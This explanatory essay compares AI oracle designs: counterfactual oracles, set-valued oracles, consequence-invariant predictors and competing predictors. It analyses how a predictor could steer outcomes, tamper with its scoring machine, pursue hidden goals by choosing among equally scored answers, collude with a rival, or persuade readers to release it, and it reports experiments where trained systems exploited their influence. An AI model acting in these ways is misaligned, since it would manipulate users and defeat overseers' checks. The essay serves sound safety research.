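Wei Dai translated the design into machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The oracle learns by supervised training, in which a program compares each answer with a label, here the recorded outcome, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The oracle's answers must not influence the labels. The oracle keeps learning for as long as people use it, so that it can adapt as the world changes. After each answer, a random draw decides whether the episode becomes a training example. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this draw an erasure.

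With erasure, only outcomes that followed a hidden answer become data. This stops each round of predictions from shaping the data for the next, a cycle described in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that affect outcomes.

Without erasure, whether the system follows this reward depends largely on the training method. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that supervised training, like repeated retraining, settles on self-fulfilling predictions. Reinforcement learning can instead try different announcements and favour the ones that score better, and those scores include the effect of the announcement. It could therefore lead the newspaper's AI to announce that a bank run was certain, because that forecast has the best expected score.

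In erased episodes depositors don't hear the forecast, so both training methods lead to the same honest forecast. Erasure therefore protects depositors even under a training method that would otherwise have taught the AI to exploit them, as long as the developers use only erased episodes to train the AI and to choose between versions of it.

### What random selection guarantees

Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The examples may become outdated, or contain coincidental patterns that don't hold in use. A capable system might also notice that it is no longer in training. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a remedy in which the training examples are drawn from the questions people actually ask, and only after the system has answered them. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot tell from a question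 whether its answer will be used for training, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in use.

Christiano thought methods that needed fewer resources would usually be enough, and that researchers would probably never need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this. He wanted to check that extreme cases had a robust solution that needed fairly few resources.

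The guarantee applies to averages over many questions. If an oracle gives dangerous answers at unpredictable moments and the erasure rate is 1 in 100, people will read 99 of those answers on average before one becomes a training example. An oracle that waited for one important question before trying to manipulate its readers would have a 99% chance of having its answer read. It could not easily do this repeatedly, since the chance that none of 300 such answers would become a training example is about 5%.

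"Behaving well" also means only scoring well. The scoring program does not correct an answer that is accurate but harmful, and nobody reads the training answers, so training never reveals how they would affect a reader. Wei Dai adds that an oracle cannot predict exactly what researchers will write, and its best attempt might resemble the writing of a person with values no human has. That attempt will still score well if it is close enough to what the researchers actually write.

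### The cost of erased examples

The oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1 answer in 100 is erased, collecting 2,000 training examples takes about 200,000 questions. A forecasting company that asks 1,000 questions a day would need 200 days, plus the wait for the last outcomes. An investor who asks one question a week would need more than 3,800 years. Rubi and Johannes note that such training is slow and expensive and misses chances to learn. The company sees the outcomes of the other 198,000 questions but can't safely train on them, because people read those forecasts.

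Developers could avoid asking most of these questions by training the oracle on historical records first and using erasures only to keep it up to date. They could also erase every answer until the oracle was good enough to be worth reading, which would reduce the number of questions from 200,000 to 2,000. In both cases the oracle might be able to distinguish the early stage from the later one. If it could, good behaviour in the early stage would not guarantee good behaviour in the later one, and Christiano's argument would apply only to examples drawn after people had started to read the answers.

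Michaël Trazzi, another critic of the design, worried that while the oracle was still learning and trying out answers more or less at random, one of them might persuade its readers to release it. Someone replied that the chance of producing such a message by accident is infinitesimal, but the chance depends on how long the message has to be. If it takes 40 bits, and the oracle gives random 40-bit answers, the chance that it appears among the 198,000 answers people read is about one in 5.6 million. If ten bits are enough to trigger a plan someone has already prepared, and the oracle gives random ten-bit answers, people will read the trigger about 190 times.

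Trazzi also thought that the zero reward in read episodes could confuse the oracle. Scores under the quadratic rule are never above zero, so an answer that the oracle has never given in an erasure episode has received only the highest possible score. If 1 in 100 episodes is an erasure, an answer tried 50 times has a 61% chance of being in this position, however bad it is. The suggested fix was to skip the learning step after read episodes instead of recording a zero, and Trazzi agreed that this would work.

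Trazzi still objected that the design then amounts to training a system in isolation and deploying it with its parameters almost fixed, which is nothing new. The reply was that Christiano's random draws keep the training examples representative as the world changes. Trazzi accepted that developers could combine early training with continued learning of this kind.

### When several answers earn the same score

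A numerical forecast has one best value under a strictly proper scoring rule, but a request for a proof, a plan or an explanation may have many answers that all earn the top score. Erasure does not determine which of them the system gives.

Suppose people ask a counterfactual oracle for a proof. In erased episodes, a checker awards 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. In the four-bit example, 0110, 1011 and 1101 are all valid, so each has an expected reward of 0.01 at an erasure rate of 1 in 100. The reward gives the oracle no reason to choose or avoid 1101, the harmful proof. More training doesn't change this, because the three proofs score equally in every training example.

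Habits left over from training then determine which proof people read. Suppose the network starts out submitting 1101 twice as often as 0110. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the network's tendency to give an answer by an amount that is, on average, proportional to

(how often it gives the answer now) × (the answer's reward − the average reward)

The second factor is the same for every valid proof, so the tendency to give 1101 grows twice as fast as the tendency to give 0110. The gap keeps widening until nearly all the network's answers are valid, and then the updates shrink towards zero. Training has therefore strengthened an initial leaning towards 1101, even though the checker gives every valid proof the same reward.

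Such habits may be harmless, like a preference for a certain notation. But an oracle that had picked up a goal during training could pursue it in every choice among valid proofs without losing any reward. It could do the same when choosing between the two drugs with equal cure rates, if the trial that follows an erasure records only cures. The counterfactual design removes only the motive to steer that the reward might create. The oracle could still steer by choosing among top-scoring answers, and it has more room to do so when there are more of them.

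Near-ties are almost as bad as exact ties. If the best plan scores 1 and a plan that serves the oracle's own goal scores 0.999, choosing the second lowers the reward by 0.001 in an erased episode, which averages only 0.00001 per question.

### Different goals, same forecasts

Inner alignment is the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on or another one that fitted the training data equally well. Forecasts of past events, which no answer could influence, are compatible with several goals:

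| What the oracle has learned to do | What it would do if it could influence events |
|---|---|
| Report its own estimate | Report its own estimate |
| Minimise the error that the scoring machine records | Tamper with the machine |
| Maximise its total accuracy over all future questions | Get people to ask many easy questions |
| Minimise its total error over all future questions | Get people to ask few questions, or none |

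Rubi and Johannes give some reasons to expect training to produce an oracle that only reports its estimate. An oracle that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out which report will score best. In training, the best report is always the estimate itself, so the second step adds nothing, and training may favour the simpler system. The difference would matter once people read the answers. If 80% and 30% were both self-fulfilling, an oracle that maximised its expected score would announce 80%, the more extreme of the two. An oracle that only reports its estimate would not favour either, so something else would determine which one it announced.

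Alex Turner worried about the case in the second row and doubted that anyone could isolate the scoring machine. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, would not optimise for hacking the machine, and that the question belonged under inner alignment. An oracle that hacked its way to a perfect score would stop receiving updates, but so would a system that escaped its training in any other way. Wei Dai concluded that people would need methods for examining how a network works inside, because its behaviour in training would not show which of the first two rows applied.

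### Whether training removes foresight

The last two rows describe oracles that are not myopic: they optimize for more than the current episode. Erasure does not make such an oracle harmless. It could skew its forecasts in a way that calms the markets. Because people read most of these forecasts, next month's prices would become easier to predict, and the oracle would score better in next month's erased episodes.

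Commenting on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described a learning method that would encourage this. After each episode, the method keeps the network if it achieved its goal and otherwise randomizes all its parameters. Networks that keep succeeding last longest, including any that use today's answer to make tomorrow's question easier.

Wei Dai replied that gradient descent instead changes the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the loss in the current episode. Shading a forecast increases that loss, so the updates discourage it. If some of the network's parameters control how far ahead it looks, training should keep turning them down until the oracle is myopic. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent but thought the worry still applied to evolutionary methods.

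Wei Dai's argument is much more convincing for an oracle that gives numerical forecasts than for one that writes proofs or plans. Suppose that shading a forecast by d lowers the oracle's score in the current episode by d² and raises its later scores by d, and that the oracle gives later scores a weight of w. It then minimises d² − wd, so it chooses d = w/2, which lowers its current score by w²/4. That reduction is 0.01 if w is 0.2, and 0.0001 if w is 0.02. Training always pushes w down, but the push weakens as w approaches zero. If the oracle can instead pursue later scores by choosing among equally valid proofs, its current score is the same for any w, so gradient descent does not push w down.

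Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was less confident that gradient descent would produce myopic systems. He argued that even if training doesn't reward foresight, farsighted systems may be simpler or easier to find. In reinforcement learning, an agent normally cares about later steps within an episode, and no separate setting controls how much it cares about the next episode. If its actions in the real world can affect later episodes, it might naturally keep caring about what happens after the current one ends.

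Wei Dai answered that an episode can consist of a single answer, so there need be no later steps for a forecasting oracle to care about. Christiano added that most learning algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the reward within an episode. This is good evidence about what the algorithm selects for, but weaker evidence about a network that already has longer-term goals and whose answers in training don't reveal them. Hubinger's concern would be more serious if developers built their oracle from a network they had first trained as an agent.

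Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that oracles will be myopic by default, but say current methods can neither guarantee myopia nor test for it. Wei Dai thought inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should look for a general solution instead of blocking each failure separately.

### Forecasting one world while acting in another

Rubi and Johannes also distinguish between the world an oracle predicts and the effects it considers when choosing its prediction. They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world. They compare a counterfactual oracle that isn't consequence-blind to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the question is about fiction but may still choose an answer that will impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could predict a world in which nobody reads its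 answer while knowing that, in the real world, somebody almost certainly will. In their view, predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

They describe two ways a network could represent the counterfactual. It might understand the real world correctly, including its own role, and predict a different world because its objective requires this. Training on erased episodes seems most likely to produce this kind of network. Alternatively, it might falsely believe that nobody will see its predictions. They would prefer the second kind, since a system that does not know it can affect the world has no reason to try, but it is much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove the network's knowledge of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it never worked out that it existed. It might work this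 out even from the fact that machines can make predictions.

Myopia could also fail to protect people if the oracle reasons as Christiano's genies might, treating its own choice as evidence of what similar systems will choose. It might accept a slightly worse score now because this would imply that other versions of itself were doing the same, which would benefit them all. Where predictions cannot affect outcomes, such an oracle gives the same answers as one that considers only what its own answer causes, so training on those cases can't select for one over the other.

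### Experiments on trained predictors

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learning systems exploit their influence when their designers don't want them to. In one test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast is zero for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

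The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This selection rewarded foresight that the gradient updates did not, so systems trained this way often made the bad forecast to get an easier next round, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

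A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Training gave no weight to later rewards, so the agent should always have defected. Simple reinforcement learning passed this test too. But in three out of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even without any selection among systems. Because the agent tended to repeat its moves, it mostly saw the reward for cooperating after it had already cooperated, and the reward for defecting after it had defected. This made cooperation look about as good as defection. The agent had no theory of decisions, but its mistake resembles treating one's own choice as evidence about other choices. The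 result also shows that giving later rewards no weight does not always produce myopic behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service whose recommendations changed its readers' interests and determined which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the makeup of the readership faster and shifted readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit their influence. One remedy was to move the systems between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

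Hudson ran a later experiment in which a network predicted the results of eight possible actions and a simulated user chose among them. Hudson deliberately included the network's influence on that choice in the training signal. The network became very accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate across all eight, because it had learned to steer the user towards actions that were easy to predict. The user's results stopped improving early. When Hudson then removed the influence from the training signal, the steering decreased. The experiment shows that training can create this steering and can reduce it, but not how often it would arise by accident. Hudson lists some ways this could happen, including competition between companies and a system trained only on historical data that learns, once people use it, that it can affect outcomes.

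No one appears to have tested a counterfactual oracle at scale. Work from 2025, such as the paper by Boeken and colleagues, proves theorems about when scoring rules encourage correct forecasts, but theorems about rewards don't show what a trained network will pursue. The closest experiment is still Armstrong and O'Rourke's small network with 26 companies. That network had no later questions to influence and no equally good answers to choose among. A more informative test would train a capable language model on erased episodes in a simulated economy, let its other answers affect that economy, and include questions with several top-scoring answers. Researchers could then check whether the model's choices among those answers made its later questions easier.

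## Designs that fix the choice or remove the interest in it

The counterfactual oracle depends on people hiding some of its answers and keeping other forecasts from revealing them. Three later designs let people read every answer: Heitzig's set-valued oracle, the disinterested predictor of Bengio and colleagues, and Hudson's competing predictors.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig's oracle answers the founder's question as she asked it by reporting a set of numbers, C, instead of picking one self-fulfilling number.

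The rule for finding C starts from what readers may do with a set. Someone who hears "30% to 50%" might decide to act on 50%, or on "30% to 40%", and Heitzig treats every such narrower reading as legitimate. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle reports C. For the empty set, f(∅) is the probability if the oracle declines to answer, which Heitzig calls the baseline. The report must satisfy

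C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

C therefore contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted some part of it, or none of it. This means that readers can't make the report wrong by which part they adopt, and the oracle can't add values that would never occur.

If the condition required only that f(C) lie in C, both {0.1} and {0.9} would pass in the founder's case, and the oracle would have to pick one. The full condition excludes both because the empty set is a subset of every set, so every acceptable report must contain the baseline, which here is 0.4.

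### Why a smallest set exists

Several sets may still satisfy the condition, so the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem (Tarski, 1955) guarantees that a smallest set exists.

Write F(C) for all the results f(C′) that come from parts of C. A larger set has all the parts of a smaller one and more, so F(C) can only grow when C grows. The theorem needs little else, and the proof is short:

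1. Call a set sealed if no reading of it leads outside it, so that F(C) ⊆ C. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is sealed, so there is at least one.
2. Let M be the set of values that belong to every sealed set. A part of M is also a part of each sealed set, so its result lies in all of them, and therefore in M. Hence M is sealed.
3. F(M) is sealed too. It lies inside M, so any part of it is a part of M, and the result is in F(M).
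4. M lies inside every sealed set, including F(M). Since F(M) also lies inside M, the two are equal.

Any set that satisfies the condition is sealed, so M lies inside all such sets and is the smallest of them. For a given f there is exactly one M, and the oracle only has to compute it. The rule also doesn't favor high or low probabilities. If someone asks about failure instead of success, the answer is the mirror image. If readers' reactions don't affect the outcome, as with an eclipse, M is a single number.

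### A worked case

Suppose readers react to the highest value in the report, so that f(C) = g(sup C), where sup C is the upper limit of C. Let g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, and let the baseline be 0.3.

The report must contain 0.3. A reader who adopts 0.3 makes the probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the report must also contain 0.38. By the same reasoning, it must contain 0.428, 0.457, 0.474 and so on, a sequence that approaches 0.5, where g(0.5) = 0.5. It must also contain 0.5, because a reader who adopts the entire sequence reacts to its upper limit. The smallest such set is this infinite sequence together with 0.5.

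An infinite list is impractical to read, so Heitzig also considers a version that may report only intervals. In this example it reports [0.3, 0.5], whereas a counterfactual oracle would report only the baseline, 0.3. Heitzig proves that the interval runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling prediction that a forecaster would reach by announcing the baseline and repeatedly correcting it. The proof assumes that g is continuous and never decreases, and that the reaction to a range of values never falls outside the reactions to the values in it.

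Rounding makes the calculation finite. If the oracle may use only two decimal places and always rounds outwards, the upper end goes from 0.30 to 0.38, 0.43, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, then stops. Rounding works less well when the answer consists of several numbers. Heitzig approximates such answers by shapes whose flat sides may face only certain directions. For five numbers, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ directions.

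Reporting an interval also meets only part of the original condition. The interval [0.3, 0.5] still can't be proved wrong, but it includes values that will never occur. For example, 0.35 can't occur because ignoring the report leads to 0.3 and adopting any part of it leads to at least 0.38.

### Wide answers and the reader's freedom

The smallest set can leave out possibilities that matter a great deal to the person asking. In Heitzig's version of the founder's story, the set contains the values from 10% to about 26% and some isolated points up to 40%. It omits 80% and 90%, although either would come true if the oracle announced it. It omits them because the founder's baseline is below 80%, and corrections that start from that baseline lead down to 10%.

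Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed variant, the smallest set that satisfies the condition and contains every self-fulfilling prediction. For the founder, this set runs from 10% to 90%, which is hardly more useful than no answer. Neither version leaves the oracle a choice, but people still have to choose between them, and Heitzig does not settle which is better.

The smallest set can also be very sensitive to the baseline. If the founder's readers met the conditions for the interval theorem, a baseline of 79% would give a report of 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% would give 81% to 90%. Anyone who could slightly change how people interpret the oracle's silence could switch the report from one to the other.

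A report that gives a wide range leaves the choice to its readers. In Heitzig's model, a founder who considers the whole range from 10% to 90% has a chance of about 41%, but if everyone settles on 90%, her chance is 90%. Readers may be the right people to make that choice, but they don't all have the same influence. A newspaper that printed only the top of the range would be choosing for everyone else.

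The condition also assumes that all readers adopt the same part of the report. Suppose the founder acts on 90% and hires a large staff, while her investors act on 10% and leave. Her chance might then be 5%, which is outside the report.

### Who estimates the reactions

The proof that the oracle has no choice left assumes that f is known. In practice, the oracle has to estimate f for every set it might report, but it observes only what happens after the one it reports. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

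Small errors in the oracle's estimate of its own influence can matter. If the oracle in the worked case thought that each point announced added 0.7 points instead of 0.6, the upper end of its report would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If it thought each point added only 0.5, the upper end would fall to 0.4. An oracle with a goal of its own could bias these estimates, and most of the outcomes that would reveal the bias are ones that would have followed reports it never made.

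Heitzig divides the work between a neural network, which estimates the reactions, and a separate program, which uses the estimates to find the set. The network's training depends only on the accuracy of its estimates, and it receives no signal about which set the program found. The fixed rule removes the choice of report, but the network's estimates are trustworthy only if the network has no interest in the result.

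### Training on a fixed dataset

Bengio and colleagues designed a training process to produce such a network, which they call the Predictor. It assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Its targets are the probabilities that follow from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, giving shorter ones more weight, and updating on a fixed dataset by the rules of probability. Given these starting weights and the data, every question with consistent premises has one correct answer. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor gives that answer to every such question.

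The dataset separates facts from claims. For example, the record "The Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth accelerates upwards" is true even though the claim it reports is false. A Predictor trained on such records has to explain why people write what they do. This is meant to keep it from imitating them and picking up their goals.

Training is consequence-invariant if the effects of the Predictor's released answers never influence how developers update it or which saved version they keep. Those effects may enter the data only in a later training run. Developers therefore couldn't select the version whose released forecasts had been most accurate, since that version might have influenced the events it forecast. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection can teach a system to influence events even when its ordinary updates don't.

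The formal definition of consequence-invariant training involves exchanging, everywhere, two futures that follow the same past and are equally likely under the starting weights. If training favoured one Predictor because it made the first future more likely, the exchange would make training favour another. Consequence-invariant training would favour the same Predictor after the exchange, because it does not favour Predictors for the futures they make more likely. Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders would find this property hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

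### Predictions as interventions

Bengio and colleagues require a Predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers to treat each answer as an intervention, as if someone else had set the number. Suppose it considers what would follow if it announced a 90% chance of a bank run. Under this requirement, the announcement can change what depositors do next, but it gives no information about the bank's past. Without it, the Predictor could easily treat the announcement as evidence and conclude that the bank was already in trouble, because it would normally announce 90% only for a bank in serious trouble.

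For each number p, the Predictor can now estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper prints p. This estimate is f(p), the quantity that Heitzig's program needs. The question "what is the chance of a run?" may have three correct answers, but it has only one once we suppose that the newspaper prints a particular p.

Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor what an intervention is by creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and including the results in the dataset. They have not built the system, so nobody knows whether what it learned from these situations would carry over to depositors.

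### No stake and no choice

Even if the Predictor has no stake in the outcome, the choice between 10% and 90% remains. Bengio and colleagues leave it to the Scaffold, which is separate, auditable code that decides what to release. If no number would match the Predictor's estimate once released, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

One suggested criterion, choosing the prediction with the lowest estimated probability of a specified harm, works well for the bank. If the harm is a run, the Scaffold would announce 10%. The founder's question has no such obvious harm. Another suggested criterion, how closely a prediction matches its own result, can't help her because the match is perfect at 10%, 80% and 90%. Heitzig offers the smallest-set rule for this step, but notes that the rule produces a set, while the Scaffold releases one output.

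An example in Bengio and colleagues' paper shows how much a Predictor with no stake in the outcome could still do if its predictions went straight to the public. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor announces a chance of moving right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so every announcement in this range is accurate. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat left and right as mirror images. If it announces 75% when the counter is three steps left of the centre, it must announce 25% when the counter is three steps right, so it can't hold the counter ten steps to the right.

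But the Predictor could announce 75% whenever the counter is left of the centre and 25% whenever it is right of it. That would keep the counter about one step from the centre on average, whereas always announcing 50% would leave it about eight steps away after 100 moves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor can steer the counter this way even if it satisfies their condition perfectly.

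### The guardrail and the safety bound

The guardrail blocks answers that add too much risk of a specified harm. It measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70.

This check applies to one answer at a time. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and their effects added up, a 1% chance of harm would rise to 60%, even though a guardrail with a limit of 0.02 would have passed every answer. Bengio and colleagues say developers must separately check, or assume, that the total stays acceptable.

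They call a Predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, over the whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share in each group is therefore at most C × R. The probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

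The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the arguments that R and C are small, since nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training does not steer towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

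They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. If one random network in a thousand had a single flaw that made it underestimate harm to vulnerable users, R could be around one in a thousand. Sampling random networks wouldn't settle the matter, because they almost never predict well, and the share with the flaw matters most among those that do.

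The argument also applies best to harms that need many false safety judgments or very large errors. Choosing between two accurate predictions may need no error at all, so protection in that case has to come from the Scaffold's criteria and the guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, questions designed to trick the system, and agents that others build on top of the Predictor. They assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting weights to cause harm, and their bound covers only a single Predictor. If the data contain no sign of a danger, even a perfect Predictor will miss it and the guardrail will let it through.

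### Making predictors compete

Hudson considers a user who must choose between actions. The user asks at least two predictors what would happen under each action, chooses an action, and scores the forecasts for it after seeing the result. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus the other's.

The quadratic rule shows why this removes the gain from steering. Let m be the true chance of a good result under the chosen action, V the variance of the result, and r₁ and r₂ the two forecasts. The first predictor's expected score is

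[−V − (m − r₁)²] − [−V − (m − r₂)²] = (m − r₂)² − (m − r₁)²

V, which gave a lone oracle a reason to make the world less uncertain, cancels here. A more predictable action raises both predictors' scores by the same amount, so neither gets ahead.

Return to the choice between action A, with a 50% chance of a good result, and action B, with a 25% chance, where a lone predictor gained by understating A. Now add a rival, and let the user believe the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action:

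| First predictor's forecasts for A and B | Second predictor's forecasts | Action taken | First predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.09 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.12 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 20%, 25% | A | 0.09 |

If only one predictor understates A or overstates B, it loses to its honest rival. If both understate A, the user takes the wrong action, but either predictor can gain 0.09 by reporting honestly instead.

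Hudson's main theorem generalises this to any number of actions and outcomes, assuming at least two predictors that all know the true probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own. In every equilibrium, the user takes the action she would have preferred had she known the true probabilities, and every predictor accurately forecasts that action's results. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can achieve that result. Rules that treat all outcomes alike are attractive because the designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good.

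The predictors have no incentive to lie about actions the user doesn't take, but they may have no strict incentive to be accurate either. Hudson shows that if the user is willing to choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, the predictors must be honest about all of those actions.

The user can find the best of 1,024 actions in ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half. But she has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to go to without saying what he would order, so a predictor could still push him towards a cheap dish by forecasting that he won't enjoy his lunch.

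### Experiments and published forecasts

Hudson tested the rule in the eight-action simulation where an ordinary network had learned to steer its user. Networks trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate across all eight actions, and the user's results kept improving after the results of the ordinary network's user had levelled off. In one version, the network competed against an identical copy of its own forecasts. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts.

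A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Training with the two slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than removing the network's influence from the training signal. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the influence. The results are encouraging, but they come from a small artificial world in which the competitors were versions of one network.

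The theorem also assumes that forecasts affect the result only through the user's choice of action. This is realistic if one official reads them in private. The assumption fails if the founder's investors also read them, or if a newspaper publishes them and thousands of its readers are depositors.

Zero-sum scoring would still help the newspaper a little. Suppose it prints one predictor's forecast, and a rival then makes its own forecast in secret. Printing a 100% chance of a run makes the true chance 94.6%, and a rival that forecasts 94.6% wins by 0.003, so the first predictor loses by an exaggeration that would have helped a lone oracle. But if the newspaper prints 10%, 60% or 90%, the rival does best by repeating the number, and both score zero. Neither predictor then has an interest in which of these three the newspaper prints, so something else has to determine the choice.

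### When one predictor knows more

The assumption that all predictors have the same information matters a lot. Under the quadratic rule, an honest and fully informed predictor's expected score is the square of its rival's error, so the predictor gains when the user picks an action whose outcome the rival predicts badly.

Suppose A has a 70% chance of a good result and B has a 5% chance. The first predictor has this information. The second has little information and honestly forecasts 50% for A and 55% for B. If the first is honest about both, the user takes A, and the first predictor scores (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. If it claims that A's chance is also 50%, the highest forecast for either option is the second predictor's 55% for B, so the user takes B. The first predictor has forecast B correctly, so it scores (0.55 − 0.05)² = 0.25. The user now has a 5% chance of a good result instead of 70%,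 and the lie about A isn't exposed because she never tries A.

Hudson leaves the case where the predictors have unequal information to future work. The two forecasts in the experiments differed slightly, which is some evidence that small differences do no harm. But these were random differences within one network, which are much milder than one predictor knowing something important that the other doesn't.

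### When predictors cooperate

Two predictors that care only about their scores have nothing to gain from a secret agreement, because the scores always add up to zero. Predictors that picked up other goals in training might cooperate anyway. In the table, both score zero whether they are both honest or both understate A. If both are understating A, their only incentive to stop is the 0.09 that either could gain by telling the truth. If each valued the user's taking B at more than 0.09, both would keep understating A.

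Cooperation is even easier when the actions are nearly tied. If A has a 50% chance and B has 49%, both predictors can forecast 48% for A. Either predictor would gain only 0.02² = 0.0004 by exposing the lie, so a very small shared interest in B would be enough to keep them cooperating.

An obvious way to give predictors equal information is to use copies of one model, but copies are also more likely to share goals and to reason alike, as Christiano's genies might. A copy that expects the other to do whatever it does will expect a score of zero whether it lies or not, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. Models from different developers might be less likely to coordinate, but they would also be less likely to have the same information.

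### What each design removes

The bank run makes it possible to compare the designs on one question. Suppose the chance of a run is 50% if the newspaper prints nothing, while 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling:

| Design | What it removes | Possible report | What still affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The answer's effect on the events that determine the reward | 50% | Depositors' reaction, which lowers the chance to 48% |
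| Set-valued oracle, with intervals | The oracle's choice of report | 10% to 50% | Which part of the range depositors act on |
| Consequence-invariant training | Any reward in training for causing one outcome instead of another | 10%, 60% or 90% | The Scaffold's criteria |
| Competing predictors | The gain in score from a more predictable outcome | 10%, 60% or 90% | Whatever breaks the tie |

The interval in the table assumes that depositors react to a range as Heitzig's theorem requires. If a run is the specified harm, the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' design would also narrow the options. Compared with silence, printing 60% raises the log-odds of a run by 0.41 and printing 90% raises them by 2.2, so a limit of 0.2 on the increase would leave 10% as the only permitted answer.

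None of the designs stops an answer from affecting the people who read it, but they differ in what people have to trust. Users of a counterfactual oracle have to trust that the hidden answers stay isolated, which depends partly on what other people's oracles publish. Users of a set-valued oracle have to trust its estimates of how people would react to reports it has never made. Consequence-invariant training requires trust in an argument about which networks training will find, and competing predictors require trust that they know the same things and don't cooperate. The isolation of a single hidden number is probably the easiest of these to check, at least when nobody else is making similar forecasts.

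All of these designs still have difficulty with requests for proofs and plans. Heitzig's rule applies to probabilities and other numerical quantities. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor also gives probabilities, so another program would have to write the proof, and that program would need a rule such as Christiano's for choosing among valid proofs. Competing predictors are more helpful for the health ministry's choice between two drugs. The ministry could ask how each drug would affect patients' kidneys and resistant strains, and then choose for itself, provided it thought to ask about both effects.

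Developers could combine these designs. Heitzig's program could use the Predictor's estimates, and a guardrail that received a range of harm estimates could block an answer if the upper end was too high. Both Heitzig's rule and the guardrail compare an answer with silence, but the guardrail mainly withholds answers when estimated harm is high, so the outcomes that follow silence would be a biased sample. Withholding a few answers at random, as the counterfactual oracle does, would show what silence normally leads to. To keep the training consequence-invariant, developers would have to save those results for the next training run.
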